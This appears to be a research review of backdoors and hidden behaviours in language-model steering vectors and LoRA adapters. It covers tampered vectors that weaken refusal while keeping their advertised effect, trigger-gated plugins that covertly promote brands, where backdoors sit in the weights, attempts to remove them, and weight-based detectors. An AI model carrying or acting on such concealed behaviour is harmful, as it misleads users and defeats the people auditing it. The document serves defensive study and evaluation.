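Separate directions do not always produce separate behaviors. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) made vectors in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B for five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk and deference to the user. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, with no cosine above 0.09, but most belonged to different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret. The vectors for tool use and risk shared a layer and had a cosine of −0.065.

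Yap ran the model through 50 tasks in which it could search the web, run code, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its actions were requests for help. All five vectors made it ask less often. Yap measured the effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. A value of 0.8 is usually considered large. Each vector changed at least one other trait as much as or more than its own. The deference vector made the model less deferential, and the persistence vector made it less persistent.

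Yap concludes that the five vectors mainly control one tendency, to act or to ask. The scoring somewhat exaggerates how much they do so, because autonomy and deference are scored in opposite directions from the same count, and a model that does nothing also scores as autonomous because it has not asked for help. The persistence and risk vectors had the largest effects on the autonomy score (d = 1.29), but they mostly stopped the model from asking without making it do anything else.

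The other three vectors did make the model act more, but in different ways. With the autonomy vector, 48% of the model's actions were running code, and with the tool-use vector, 88% were web searches. Whether Yap found one behavior or three related ones is therefore debatable, but there were fewer than five. Users also can't rely on a vector's name to know what it does.

Steering vectors work better for some behaviors than for others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made a separate vector for each of 50 behaviors in Llama 3.1 8B and had an AI judge score how strongly each behavior appeared, from 0 to 100. Steering did slightly better than describing the behavior in the prompt for personality traits (91 against 88) and for misaligned behaviors such as deception (71 against 69). It did much worse for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51 against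 89).

Bas and Novak infer that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. Yet Llama already knew enough about Marie Curie to imitate her when prompted, so the vector failed to draw on knowledge the model had. Vectors trained to reproduce a single text can store over a thousand tokens, so the failure may come from how Bas and Novak obtained theirs.

Steering also made the answers worse. Their average relevance to the question was 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting, and coherence fell from about 88 to 49. Users would notice this, so a vector would have to do much less damage to keep a behavior hidden.

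### Different vectors with the same effect

If several directions can produce one behavior, a vector's direction does not identify what it does. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this. For small changes, adding a vector v at strength c changes the model's output scores by about cJv, where J is a matrix that describes how each score responds to each entry of the activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

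J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding any multiple of v₀ to v therefore gives a different vector with the same effect, and there are infinitely many of these.

The proof covers only small changes, for which this linear approximation holds. It also requires that a suitable v₀ exists. J differs between inputs, so a single v₀ must satisfy Jv₀ = 0 for every input's J. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that there are many such directions, because Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 200 prompts varied along only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But this measures how activations vary, not how the output responds to them, and they acknowledge that they have not proved a link between the two.

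The experiments used five traits, such as politeness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random vector at right angles to the steering vector barely changed how strongly the trait appeared, with an average d of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. But the random vectors had a length of only 1. In a second test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector, and it moved the raw output scores 85% to 105% as much as steering did in Qwen and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. The two vectors might make the model equally polite, but their effects on it were clearly different.

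Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random vector moved the scores more than the perpendicular change did. In Qwen, the perpendicular change had 0.67 to 0.73 times the effect of the random replacement. Geometry alone would predict about this ratio, because the distance between two random vectors of equal length is √2 times their length, and 1/√2 is 0.71. The Qwen results are therefore weak evidence that the perpendicular directions have unusually little effect. Llama's ratios were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68.

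Other experiments support a weaker conclusion, that quite different vectors can do the same job. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) compared vectors made from seven types of prompt and found that they pointed in different directions but worked about equally well overall. Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function several times from different starting points, and these vectors also had low cosine similarity with each other.

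A third-party vector that points in a different direction from a trusted vector for the same purpose has not necessarily been tampered with. Testing only its advertised effect could also miss a component that leaves that effect unchanged and alters something else.

### What happens when vectors are summed

If software adds two steering vectors at the same layer, the model receives only their sum:

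h′ = h + c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ = h + v, where v = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂

A single vector in a file could therefore be the sum of several others. You can't tell from the vector alone how many were added, because any vector can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. Within the linear approximation, the effects of the added vectors also add, since Jv = c₁Jv₁ + c₂Jv₂. At higher strengths, the later layers can make these effects interfere with each other.

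Strength is another limit, because a model stops making sense if the total vector is too large. If n vectors of equal length are at right angles and their sum may not exceed a certain length, each can have only 1/√n of that length, which is 71% for two vectors and 50% for four. In Cao and colleagues' results, even reducing the strength to 80% of the original, from 2.5 to 2, cut the rate of harmful answers from 37% to 9%. The calculation is only a rough guide, because Yap found that the size of vector a model tolerates also depends on the vector's direction.

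In *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried combining a vector that makes a model promote a brand with a method that makes it refuse harmful requests. Without steering, the model mentioned the brand in 38% of its answers to shopping questions and refused 74% of harmful requests. These figures appear to be for Llama-3.2-3B and Coca-Cola.

| Steering | Brand mentions | Refusals |
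|---|---|---|
| Refusal method 1 | 22% | 94% |
| Refusal method 2 | 31% | 92% |
| Brand vector 1 | 89% | 64% |
| Brand vector 2 | 87% | 78% |
| Refusal 1 + brand 1 | 78% | 64% |
| Refusal 1 + brand 2 | 73% | 56% |
| Refusal 2 + brand 1 | 80% | 68% |
| Refusal 2 + brand 2 | 76% | 58% |

When a refusal method was added to a brand vector, the brand vector kept most of its effect, while the refusal method lost nearly all of its own. With the second brand vector, adding a refusal method even made the model refuse less often than it did with the brand vector alone. At least one of the refusal methods adjusts its strength to the input, so this isn't a clean test of adding two constant vectors. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by van der Weij and colleagues (2024) that steering works less well for several behaviors at once, and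 these results fit that finding.

No published study seems to have kept adding behaviors to one vector until the behaviors stopped working. The earlier estimate, based on stored bits, was that a single vector could hold up to about 200 arbitrary pairs of trigger and payload, but experiments have shown only one or two effects at a time.

### Side effects that are always on

People share steering vectors online, and a shared vector can have an effect that its description leaves out. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) studies vectors that have their advertised effect but also make the model answer harmful requests. The paper tests four advertised effects on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B: writing in Spanish, in French, in lowercase and with bold text.

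With the tampered vectors, the models answered 20% to 55% of harmful requests. With clean vectors at the same strength, they answered less than 11% in seven of the eight cases and 25% in the other. The largest increase, from 4% to 55%, was with the vector for lowercase writing in Llama. The tampered vectors' advertised effect stayed within 11 percentage points of the clean vectors' in every case and was sometimes stronger. The lowercase vector for Gemma was weak even when clean, making the model write in lowercase only 14% of the time.

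The vector weakens refusal on every input, so the hidden effect needs no secret trigger. It shows only when somebody makes a harmful request, so testing the vector on ordinary questions will not reveal it. A user who also tests harmful requests and compares the answers with those of the unsteered model has a good chance of noticing it.

Such effects can also arise by accident. Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested vectors that nobody had tampered with, for traits such as openness and sycophancy, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Some vectors raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) by up to 57 percentage points, and others lowered it by up to 50. On harmful requests without jailbreak wording, the change was usually below 15 points. A vector that weakens refusal is therefore not proof of an attack, though it is still a reason for concern.

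Both studies link the effect to a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal, which Arditi and colleagues identified in 2024. In Aidakhmetov and colleagues' experiments, clean vectors were almost perpendicular to this direction, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10, while tampered vectors had cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with its opposite. This geometry helps explain how one vector can have both effects. The tampered Llama lowercase vector had a cosine of 0.48 with the opposite direction, but its perpendicular component still had 88% of the vector's full length, which leaves plenty for the advertised effect.

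It also suggests a defense. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, one can remove it from the vector:

v′ = v − (v · r)r

For the tampered vectors, this removed an average of 82% of the increase in harmful answers and changed the advertised effect by at most 9 points. Aidakhmetov and colleagues also considered rejecting any vector whose cosine with the opposite of the refusal direction exceeds a threshold. In their strongest case, an attacker limited to a cosine of at most 0.10 achieved only 5.7%, compared with 4.3% for the clean vector.

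The same correction was much less effective on the vectors in Li and colleagues' study, where it typically reduced the change in jailbreak success by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers restore what the correction removed. The correction worked better on the tampered vectors because their harmful component lay mostly along the one direction it removes. It would probably do little against a hidden effect unrelated to refusal.

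Two other checks failed. If a shared vector comes with the texts used to compute it, a user can recompute it and confirm that the numbers match. But a match shows only that the vector came from those texts, which someone may have altered. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect 960 such texts for signs of harm or tampering, it flagged 17.

### Side effects that need a trigger

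Yan and colleagues also studied a plugin whose hidden effect appears only on certain subjects. It is advertised as making a model refuse harmful requests, and it does this well, but when a user asks a shopping question, it steers the model towards a particular brand. The plugin contains two vectors and a small gate that reads the model's activations and chooses between them, so neither vector has to detect the subject.

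With the tampered plugin, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters mentioned the chosen brand in 62% to 100% of their answers to shopping questions, across six brands. Models often mention famous brands anyway, so the right comparison is an honest refusal plugin, which gave a range of 0% to 62%. Compared with the honest plugin, the tampered one raised the mention rate by anywhere from 13 percentage points, for Adidas in Qwen-2.5-14B, to 91, for Mercedes in Llama-3.1-8B. The models refused harmful requests equally often with either plugin, between 96% and 100% of the time, so testing the advertised function would not distinguish the two.

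The trigger here is an everyday subject, so a user who asked about soft drinks or cars could see the payload without knowing that a trigger existed. Because one biased recommendation would look normal, the user would have to ask many such questions with and without the plugin to detect the bias. Yan and colleagues also propose a defense meant to detect and suppress unusual changes to the activations while the model runs. They state that it cuts the attack's success by 80%, but their evaluation doesn't test it.

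Wang and colleagues' constant vector responded to a trigger without a gate, but it had no advertised task. No one has yet tested whether one constant vector can do a useful task and also hide a backdoor with a secret trigger.

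## Where hidden behaviors sit and whether they can be removed

A user who finds a backdoor in a useful adapter might want to remove it and keep the rest of the adapter. If several backdoors depend on the same part of the adapter, removing one could disable the others, including any the user has not found. If each depends on a separate part, the others will keep working.

### Tracing a backdoor to particular matrices

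Activation patching tests which parts of a model a behavior depends on. Researchers run the model with and without the trigger, save one component's activations from one run, and insert them into the other. If the output changes a lot, that component carries information about the trigger. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, measure the effect of component l as

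Δ_l = log p(y | x̃, a_l(x̃) ← a_l(x)) − log p(y | x̃)

Here x contains the real trigger, x̃ contains a fake one, a_l is the component's activation, and y is the first token of the payload. The arrow marks the replacement.

Lelle patched between two adapters instead of two inputs. One adapter was clean, and the other had a backdoor learned from 25 poisoned examples. For 30 malicious prompts containing the trigger, Lelle saved the outputs of one kind of matrix under the clean adapter and inserted them into the model running the backdoored adapter, four consecutive layers at a time. The model has 28 layers, so there were 25 possible four-layer windows. Without patching, the backdoor worked on 73% of these prompts.

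| Patched matrix | Lowest attack success rate | Layers patched | Windows that gave less than 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP down-projection | 3% | 18–21 | 13 of 25 |
| MLP gate | 10% | 17–20 | 6 of 25 |
| Attention value | 47% | 20–23 | 0 of 25 |

The trigger response therefore depends mainly on the MLPs in the middle and late layers. The down-projection is the last matrix in an MLP, so patching its output replaces everything the MLP adds to the residual stream, including the effect of any change to the gate matrix. It is not surprising, then, that this patch had the largest effect. The amount of change in a matrix was a poor guide to its importance. On average, updates to gate matrices were 2.9% larger in backdoored adapters than in clean ones, while updates to down-projections were 1.9% larger.

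Attention may still play a part, because Lelle patched only the value matrices, which determine what information attention copies, and not the query and key matrices. The backdoor that Wang and colleagues put in a steering vector seemed to work through queries. Lelle's experiment also compared only one pair of adapters.

### Backdoors that use what the model already has

A backdoor can reuse parts of the model that also produce ordinary behavior. Lasnier and colleagues studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers deliberately included harmless triggers in the pretraining data that make the model switch from English to French or German. For each language, the researchers ranked attention heads by their effect on the trigger response and, separately, by their effect on ordinary writing in that language. Three to six of the top ten heads appeared in both lists, when chance would give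 almost no overlap. Disabling those heads to stop the backdoor could therefore damage the model's ordinary French or German.

*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) examined the same triggers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Some features responded almost perfectly to the trigger, but switching them off often did nothing. This was usually true of features in the attention and MLP outputs. Features in the residual stream gave more control. In one test on the 8-billion-parameter model, switching off a set of them cut the rate of switching to French by 79 percentage points. The French and German triggers shared some features in that model but not in the 1-billion-parameter one.

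Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, searched for features that very different backdoors have in common. They ran a clean Qwen3-8B and a backdoored version on the same triggered prompts and calculated how much each feature's average activity changed between the two. They did this for three backdoors and kept the ten features that changed most for each. Five features appeared in at least two of these lists. The table shows how much subtracting each of the five lowered the attack success rate for those three backdoors and four others.

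| Backdoor | F3459 | F25828 | F33881 | F40485 | F59906 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 98% | 89% | 98% | 16% | 56% |
| Fixed threatening message | 100% | 97% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Refusal to work without a password | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Refusal of ordinary requests | 0% | 100% | 44% | 68% | 30% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 14% | 81% | 79% | 8% | 65% |
| Wrong sentiment label, from LoRA | 0% | 0% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
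| Wrong sentiment label, from direct weight editing | 22% | 5% | 42% | 7% | 3% |

No feature worked on all seven backdoors, so the table supports a weaker version of Mahmoud and colleagues' conclusion that many backdoors pass through a shared bottleneck. The password lock is a special case because its trigger restores normal behavior instead of causing abnormal behavior. But even the two sentiment backdoors, which have the same payload, responded differently depending on how the researchers planted them.

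Each backdoor was also in its own model. The overlap shows that separately trained backdoors tend to use the same features of the base model, so two backdoors in one adapter plausibly would too. To test this directly, researchers have to put several backdoors in one model and remove one.

### Removing one backdoor out of eight

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* reports such a test on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families. The researchers trained each model for 50 steps on web text, with 1% of the examples devoted to each backdoor. The Gaperon models already had French and German triggers from pretraining, so the researchers added only the other six. Some of the uppercase and lowercase backdoors barely worked in the smaller models.

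To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for another 20 steps on text in which 1% of the examples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by an ordinary continuation, which teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Each removal started from the model with all eight backdoors, so it shows the effect of unlearning just one. A control model received the same training without any triggers, and all its backdoors kept working. Most of the models scored within about a point of the control on three standard tests.

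In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German, uppercase or lowercase backdoor also suppressed the French one. Most of these effects were mutual. The exceptions were the two backdoors that make the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They still worked nearly every time after the researchers removed any of the other six, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence relies on a broader or more robust mechanism than a change of style or language.

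They also tried to explain which removals spread. For a given trigger, they measured how much each attention head and MLP changed its activations when they removed that backdoor directly (d*), and how much it changed when they removed a different one (d). The distance between the two removals is

D = Σ_l |d_l − d*_l|

The first backdoor worked less often as this distance shrank. The rank correlation was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in the larger Gaperon model. Success typically stayed high until D passed a threshold, then fell sharply.

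This correlation is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. Two models that don't respond to a trigger will probably have similar activations on it, whatever the cause. D also compares only the size of the change in each component, so two changes of equal size in opposite directions would count as identical.

A simpler explanation is that the models learned to ignore odd strings of words. All eight triggers are sequences of three rare words in the middle of ordinary text. The researchers also tested a different kind of trigger, a row of ten owl emojis, for the positive-sentiment backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This test can't settle the question because it covered only one pair of backdoors, and the two had influenced each other only weakly in the main experiment.

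The researchers changed all the model's weights, rather than training an adapter, both to plant the backdoors and to remove them. Backdoors in an adapter have fewer directions available and may overlap more, so removing one might affect more of the others, but that is a guess. The researchers propose that a defender could plant a known backdoor and then remove it, in the hope of removing unknown ones too. An adapter's user could try this, but a backdoor with a fixed payload, such as a malicious link, would resemble the two that survived best.

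### Projecting out one direction per matrix

Subspace projection edits an adapter's weights directly instead of retraining them. An adapter adds BAx to a matrix's output, so its contribution always lies in the space spanned by B's r columns. If one direction in that space carries the backdoor, a user can subtract it from B.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, estimate this direction separately for every adapted matrix. They run 12 ordinary instructions through the model, alone and with each of six short endings. Let z be the average activation entering the matrix without an ending, and z_t the average with ending t. The ending changes what the adapter adds by

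δ = BA(z_t − z)

This gives 72 differences for each matrix. They subtract the mean of the differences and find the direction u, scaled to length 1, along which they vary most. The repaired adapter keeps A and replaces B with

B′ = (I − uuᵀ)B

where I is the identity matrix. The adapter can then no longer add anything along u.

The main test used a rank-8 adapter for Qwen2.5-0.5B, trained on 1,000 ordinary instructions and 50 poisoned ones whose payload was a command to run a dummy script. Before projection, the exact trigger worked every time, and the attack success rate across 20 different endings was 60.4%. Projection reduced that rate to 0%. On 1,000 further prompts built from instructions not used in the repair, the rate fell from 70.3% to 0%. The method also worked on Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters and on InternLM2.5-1.8B.

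Projection failed on Spark-X2.6-4B, where the exact trigger still worked every time. Fu and Gao had to shrink all of B to 30% of its size before the backdoor stopped working, which suggests that it was spread over all eight directions. Projection also left a 54% success rate in a Qwen adapter whose trigger was a style of sentence instead of a phrase, but removing six directions reduced that rate to zero.

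The results also qualify Lelle's finding about MLPs. Editing only the MLP matrices reduced the attack success rate to 0%, while editing only the attention matrices left it at 46%, but the MLP edits were much larger overall. When Fu and Gao limited every edit to the same total size, changing the last third of the layers worked best (12.5%, against 30.4% for the MLP matrices alone). Editing only the first or middle third made the backdoor more active than before, at 71% and 67%. The payload also began to appear on many prompts without a trigger.

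### Why harmless endings find the same direction

The six endings do not have to include the trigger. Polite phrases such as "thank you" work as well, and a theorem in the paper helps explain why. Any matrix B can be written as

B = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

with σ₁ the largest of the σ values. B turns an input along v₁ into an output along u₁ and multiplies it by σ₁, and it multiplies every other direction by less. Suppose an ending changes the r numbers that A computes by a vector a. If θ is the angle between the resulting output Ba and u₁, then

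tan θ ≤ (σ₂/σ₁) × ‖a⊥‖ / |v₁ᵀa|

where a⊥ is the part of a at right angles to v₁. Whatever the ending is, B tilts its effect towards u₁, provided that a has some component along v₁. A second part of the theorem gives a similar bound for the main direction of all the differences together. In practice, the direction found with polite endings had a median cosine of 0.92 with u₁, and the direction found with endings that included the real trigger had a median cosine of 0.88.

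The theorem applies to every adapter, with or without a backdoor. It explains why different endings lead to the same direction, but not the experimental finding that removing that direction stops the payload. It also fits Lelle's observation that backdoored adapters are hardly more concentrated in a single direction than clean ones, since clean adapters have a strongest direction too.

Applying the method to a clean adapter therefore removes something useful. Fu and Gao tried it on one trained to give short replies, and the average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, close to the base model's 141. In the backdoored adapter, the main direction of the trigger response also overlapped heavily with the main direction of the ordinary task, with an average squared cosine of 0.55, compared with 0.125 for random directions in eight dimensions. A variant of the method that protected the ordinary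 task's direction left the backdoor with a success rate of 27.5%.

### Several backdoors in one adapter

Fu and Gao also tested adapters with more than one backdoor. In an adapter with three triggers, each with a different payload, the triggers worked 94% of the time. Projection with polite endings reduced this to zero, as did projection with endings that included just one of the three real triggers. This suggests that a user who knows one backdoor can disable others in the same adapter. An adapter with five triggers and five payloads gave the same result.

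Another adapter had two less similar payloads, a computer command and a paragraph of Chinese phishing text. A single direction still accounted for 81% of the variation in the trigger responses, and the next accounted for 10%. Removing the first direction stopped both payloads. Fu and Gao interpret that direction as a general switch that replaces the normal reply with a fixed text.

This is the best evidence that several hidden behaviors in one adapter can share a mechanism. But by the theorem, B tilts every change towards u₁, so the responses to two triggers would look similar even if the backdoors had little else in common. The single edit that disabled both backdoors is stronger evidence than the 81%. All the payloads were fixed texts that replaced the normal answer, so a backdoor that slightly biases an otherwise normal answer might not need the same switch.

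Fu and Gao report that another adapter, trained with ten conflicting targets, never learned a working backdoor. Interference might explain this, but contradictory training examples could cause the same failure even in an adapter with ample capacity.

### Suppression and erasure

Traces of a backdoor may remain in the weights even after its trigger stops working. To test this, Fu and Gao merged each repaired adapter into the base model, attached a new rank-8 adapter, and trained it on five poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate on 12 prompts after one and two passes over those examples. Loss is the average training loss during the first pass, and a lower value means the model predicted the payload better.

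| Starting point | After one pass | After two passes | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter with one direction removed | 100% | 100% | 0.40 |
| Clean base model | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Backdoored adapter with B set to zero | 0% | 100% | 2.27 |
| Backdoored adapter with six directions removed from A and B | 0% | 100% | 1.98 |
| Adapter trained only on ordinary data | 0% | 42% | 3.02 |

The repaired adapter regained its backdoor after one pass over five examples. But the clean base model learned the same backdoor after two passes over them. A 100% success rate after two passes is therefore no evidence that anything survived the repair, because this small model can learn the backdoor from scratch that quickly.

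The difference after one pass does need an explanation. The repaired adapter clearly started closer to the payload. Its loss of 0.40 corresponds to a typical probability of about 67% for each correct token, compared with 10% for the base model's loss of 2.27. When Fu and Gao removed more directions, one round at a time, success after one pass stayed at 100% for two rounds and then fell to 75%, 42%, 8% and finally 0%. Randomly rotating the backdoored adapter's B also reduced success to 0% without changing the size of the update, so what remained was specific to the backdoor's directions.

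What projection leaves behind may not be the whole backdoor. The adapter had learned both to recognize the trigger and to write a particular command, and retaining either would make relearning faster. An adapter that had learned to write the command without any trigger would be a useful comparison. The paper's title is accurate in that projection leaves something behind, but this shortens relearning by only one pass over five examples.

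Fu and Gao offer a gradient-based explanation. Projection changes B but not A, so A still responds to the trigger, and further training of the same adapter pushes B back towards the missing direction. They confirmed this push in all 168 adapted matrices. But this explanation can't account for the results in the table, because merging leaves no separate A to retrain. The adapter with B set to zero, which kept its A until the merge, behaved just like the base model.

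The practical risk from relearning is also limited. The test requires training on the trigger and payload again, and anyone who can do that could put the same backdoor in a clean model with one more pass. The test does not show that ordinary fine-tuning would bring the backdoor back.

Removing six of the eight directions eliminated the head start, but it also removed about two-thirds of the B matrix. Fu and Gao then replaced the removed directions with ones from an adapter trained on ordinary data, which lowered success after two passes to 25%. This repair requires a trusted adapter, though, and a user who already has one for the same task has little reason to repair a suspect one.

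### Steering against the payload

Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, leave the adapter's weights alone and add steering vectors while the model runs. Their method is for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests. They average a model's activations on harmful prompts and subtract the average on harmless ones, which gives its refusal direction at each layer. They do this for the base model and for the model with the suspect adapter. At each of the last eight layers, the patch then changes the activation h to

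h′ = h + 1.1b + 0.6o

Here b is the base model's refusal direction, and o is the part of the adapted model's refusal direction perpendicular to b, both scaled to length 1. In effect, the patch pushes the model towards refusing, whatever the trigger was.

Huo and colleagues tested five kinds of backdoor in rank-32 adapters for math problems, including one with three independent triggers that had the same payload. They repeated the tests with adapters for commonsense questions.

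| Base model | All five kinds, math (average) | Three triggers, math | Three triggers, commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77% → 39% | 69% → 26% | 63% → 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% → 40% | 69% → 30% | 71% → 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 78% → 50% | 70% → 32% | 80% → 67% |

The adapters with three triggers were no harder to defend against than the others, which makes sense because the patch acts on the payload and all three triggers had the same one. Accuracy on the math problems changed by at most two points. The results don't cover adapters with three different payloads. A second backdoor that recommended a brand, for example, would not need to overcome refusal, so the patch would probably not stop it.

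Even for the shared payload, the backdoor still worked on at least a quarter of the triggered prompts in most cases. When Huo and colleagues trained adapters to preserve the base model's refusal directions, the patch's average reduction fell from 56% to 22%. Fine-tuning on 300 clean math problems had almost no effect, which agrees with earlier findings that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to remove backdoors from adapters.

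The patch suppresses a backdoor without trying to erase it, and the backdoor returns if the user runs the adapter without the patch. Fu and Gao report that "LoRA-Patch" fails their relearning test after one pass, but they tested a version that edits B. The published method edits no weights, so that result doesn't apply to it directly.

### What one removal says about the rest of the file

Successfully removing one backdoor is evidence about another only if the removal affected something they share. Teaching a model to ignore one trigger may weaken backdoors with similar triggers or related payloads. Projection may disable every backdoor that replaces the normal answer with fixed text. Steering towards refusal helps only against payloads that the model would otherwise refuse to produce.

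A user who doesn't know what else is in the file can confirm only that the known backdoor has stopped working, not which of these cases applies. The broad dispositions in *AuditBench* have no trigger for the model to ignore, and none of the adapter experiments here tried to remove such a disposition.

If an adapter contains a backdoor, either its producer planted it or someone tampered with the training data. Both make other hidden behaviors more likely, and repairing the adapter does not change that. Fu and Gao found that setting B to zero stopped the backdoor in every model they tested, as it must if the base model is clean. But this would also remove every other behavior in the adapter, including the one the user downloaded it for.

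## Tests of methods that detect hidden behaviors

A user has to find a hidden behavior before deciding whether to repair the file or discard it, and ordinary security software doesn't help much. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model file, which malware scanners can look for, from a backdoor the model has learned. A learned backdoor consists only of weights that look like any others.

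Detectors for learned backdoors examine an adapter's weights, the model's answers or its activations. Most flag a file or a prompt as suspicious, and a few recover a trigger. None of the tests below shows that a method can count the behaviors in a file.

### Singular values

One can split a matrix's weight delta into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. A backdoor might show up as one unusually strong direction.

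Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested this idea on rank-16 adapters for the four attention matrices of a single layer. For each matrix, they calculated the largest singular value σ₁, the overall size of the delta, and its kurtosis, which is high when a few individual weights are extreme. Two more statistics measure how far the strongest direction dominates the others:

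E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

H = −Σ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

E is high and H is low when one direction dominates. Each adapter has 20 statistics, five for each of four matrices. The researchers trained a simple classifier on these statistics for each of three base models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using 400 clean adapters and 100 backdoored ones. Each classifier correctly identified all 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters in a new test set.

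The test backdoors were of the same two kinds as those in the training set, triggered by either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:". The result therefore shows that the classifier can recognize familiar attacks, but not that it would recognize a new one. The classifier raised no false alarms on 50 clean adapters, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%, which matters when screening a whole hub.

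The strongest direction sometimes revealed the payload too. For one matrix in the Llama adapters, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues listed the 20 tokens this direction favored most. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a form of the payload word "HACK" ranked around fifth on average, but at 1% it was usually missing from the list.

### A weight statistic that did not transfer

Detection studies often report an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

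Lelle measured the size of the delta in each of an adapter's 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of those sizes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this statistic separated 30 backdoored adapters from 4 clean ones with an AUC of 1.00. Lelle selected it from 19 candidates, but the result is unlikely to be luck, because a meaningless statistic would put all 30 backdoored adapters above all 4 clean ones only about once in 46,000 tries. However, the highest clean value and the lowest backdoored value differed by only about 1%, and four clean adapters are too few to show where a threshold should go.

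On Qwen2.5-7B, the AUC of the same statistic fell to 0.65, and no similar statistic exceeded 0.70. The random starting values used in training affected the weights more than the number of poisoned examples did. On Llama-3.2-1B the AUC was 0.56, although a different statistic, the average size of the deltas, perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in a small set. Thresholds didn't transfer between ranks either. The threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. A user would therefore need trusted adapters with the same rank and base model to set a new threshold.

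Weight analysis generally seems to work less well on larger models. Khilar cites the final report of TrojAI, a US research program on backdoor detection, which concluded that weight analysis works best on small models when trusted models are available for comparison, and much less well on large, complex models.

The two adapter studies also found different signs of a backdoor. In the adapters tested by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, overall size and the largest singular value were weak indicators on their own, with average AUCs of 0.57 to 0.65, while the other three statistics reached 0.75 to 0.98. In Lelle's adapters, size worked best, and several measures of how far one direction dominates were close to chance, at 0.52 to 0.64. The studies examined different matrices and payloads, which may explain the conflict, but neither pattern can be a universal sign of a backdoor.

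Both methods give one score per file. A file with ten backdoors might score higher than a file with one, but neither study included adapters with several distinct backdoors, so the score can't be used to count backdoors.

### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method recovers part of the trigger instead of a score, and it does so without running the suspect model. It relies on the idea that a model trained to watch for a token must have changed the matrices that read that token. For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar measured the typical activation x(k) that the token produces at the input of a given matrix in the base model. The effect of fine-tuning on that token is then

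s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

Ranking tokens by s(k) doesn't work well, because all fine-tunes of the same base model tend to amplify the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the correlation of these values was 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token with its own average μ(k) and standard deviation d(k) across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / d(k)

The method returns the token with the highest z anywhere in the early layers, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. Khilar fixed these rules before training models with new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium, the top token was part of the trigger. For "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". The training data also paired decoys such as "Quartz tally:" with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding a familiar prefix.

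All of these models were full fine-tunes with fewer than 400 million parameters, and one in eight of their training examples contained the trigger. The same calculation is possible for LoRA because an adapter supplies ΔW directly, but Khilar did not test it. The auditor also needs about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, though they don't have to be for the same task.

The token that the method names is evidence of what the model was trained on, but confirming that a backdoor works still requires running the model. In one Qwen model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the method still ranked the trigger first. In a model with a working backdoor, resetting every weight that the method reads left the attack success rate at 97%.

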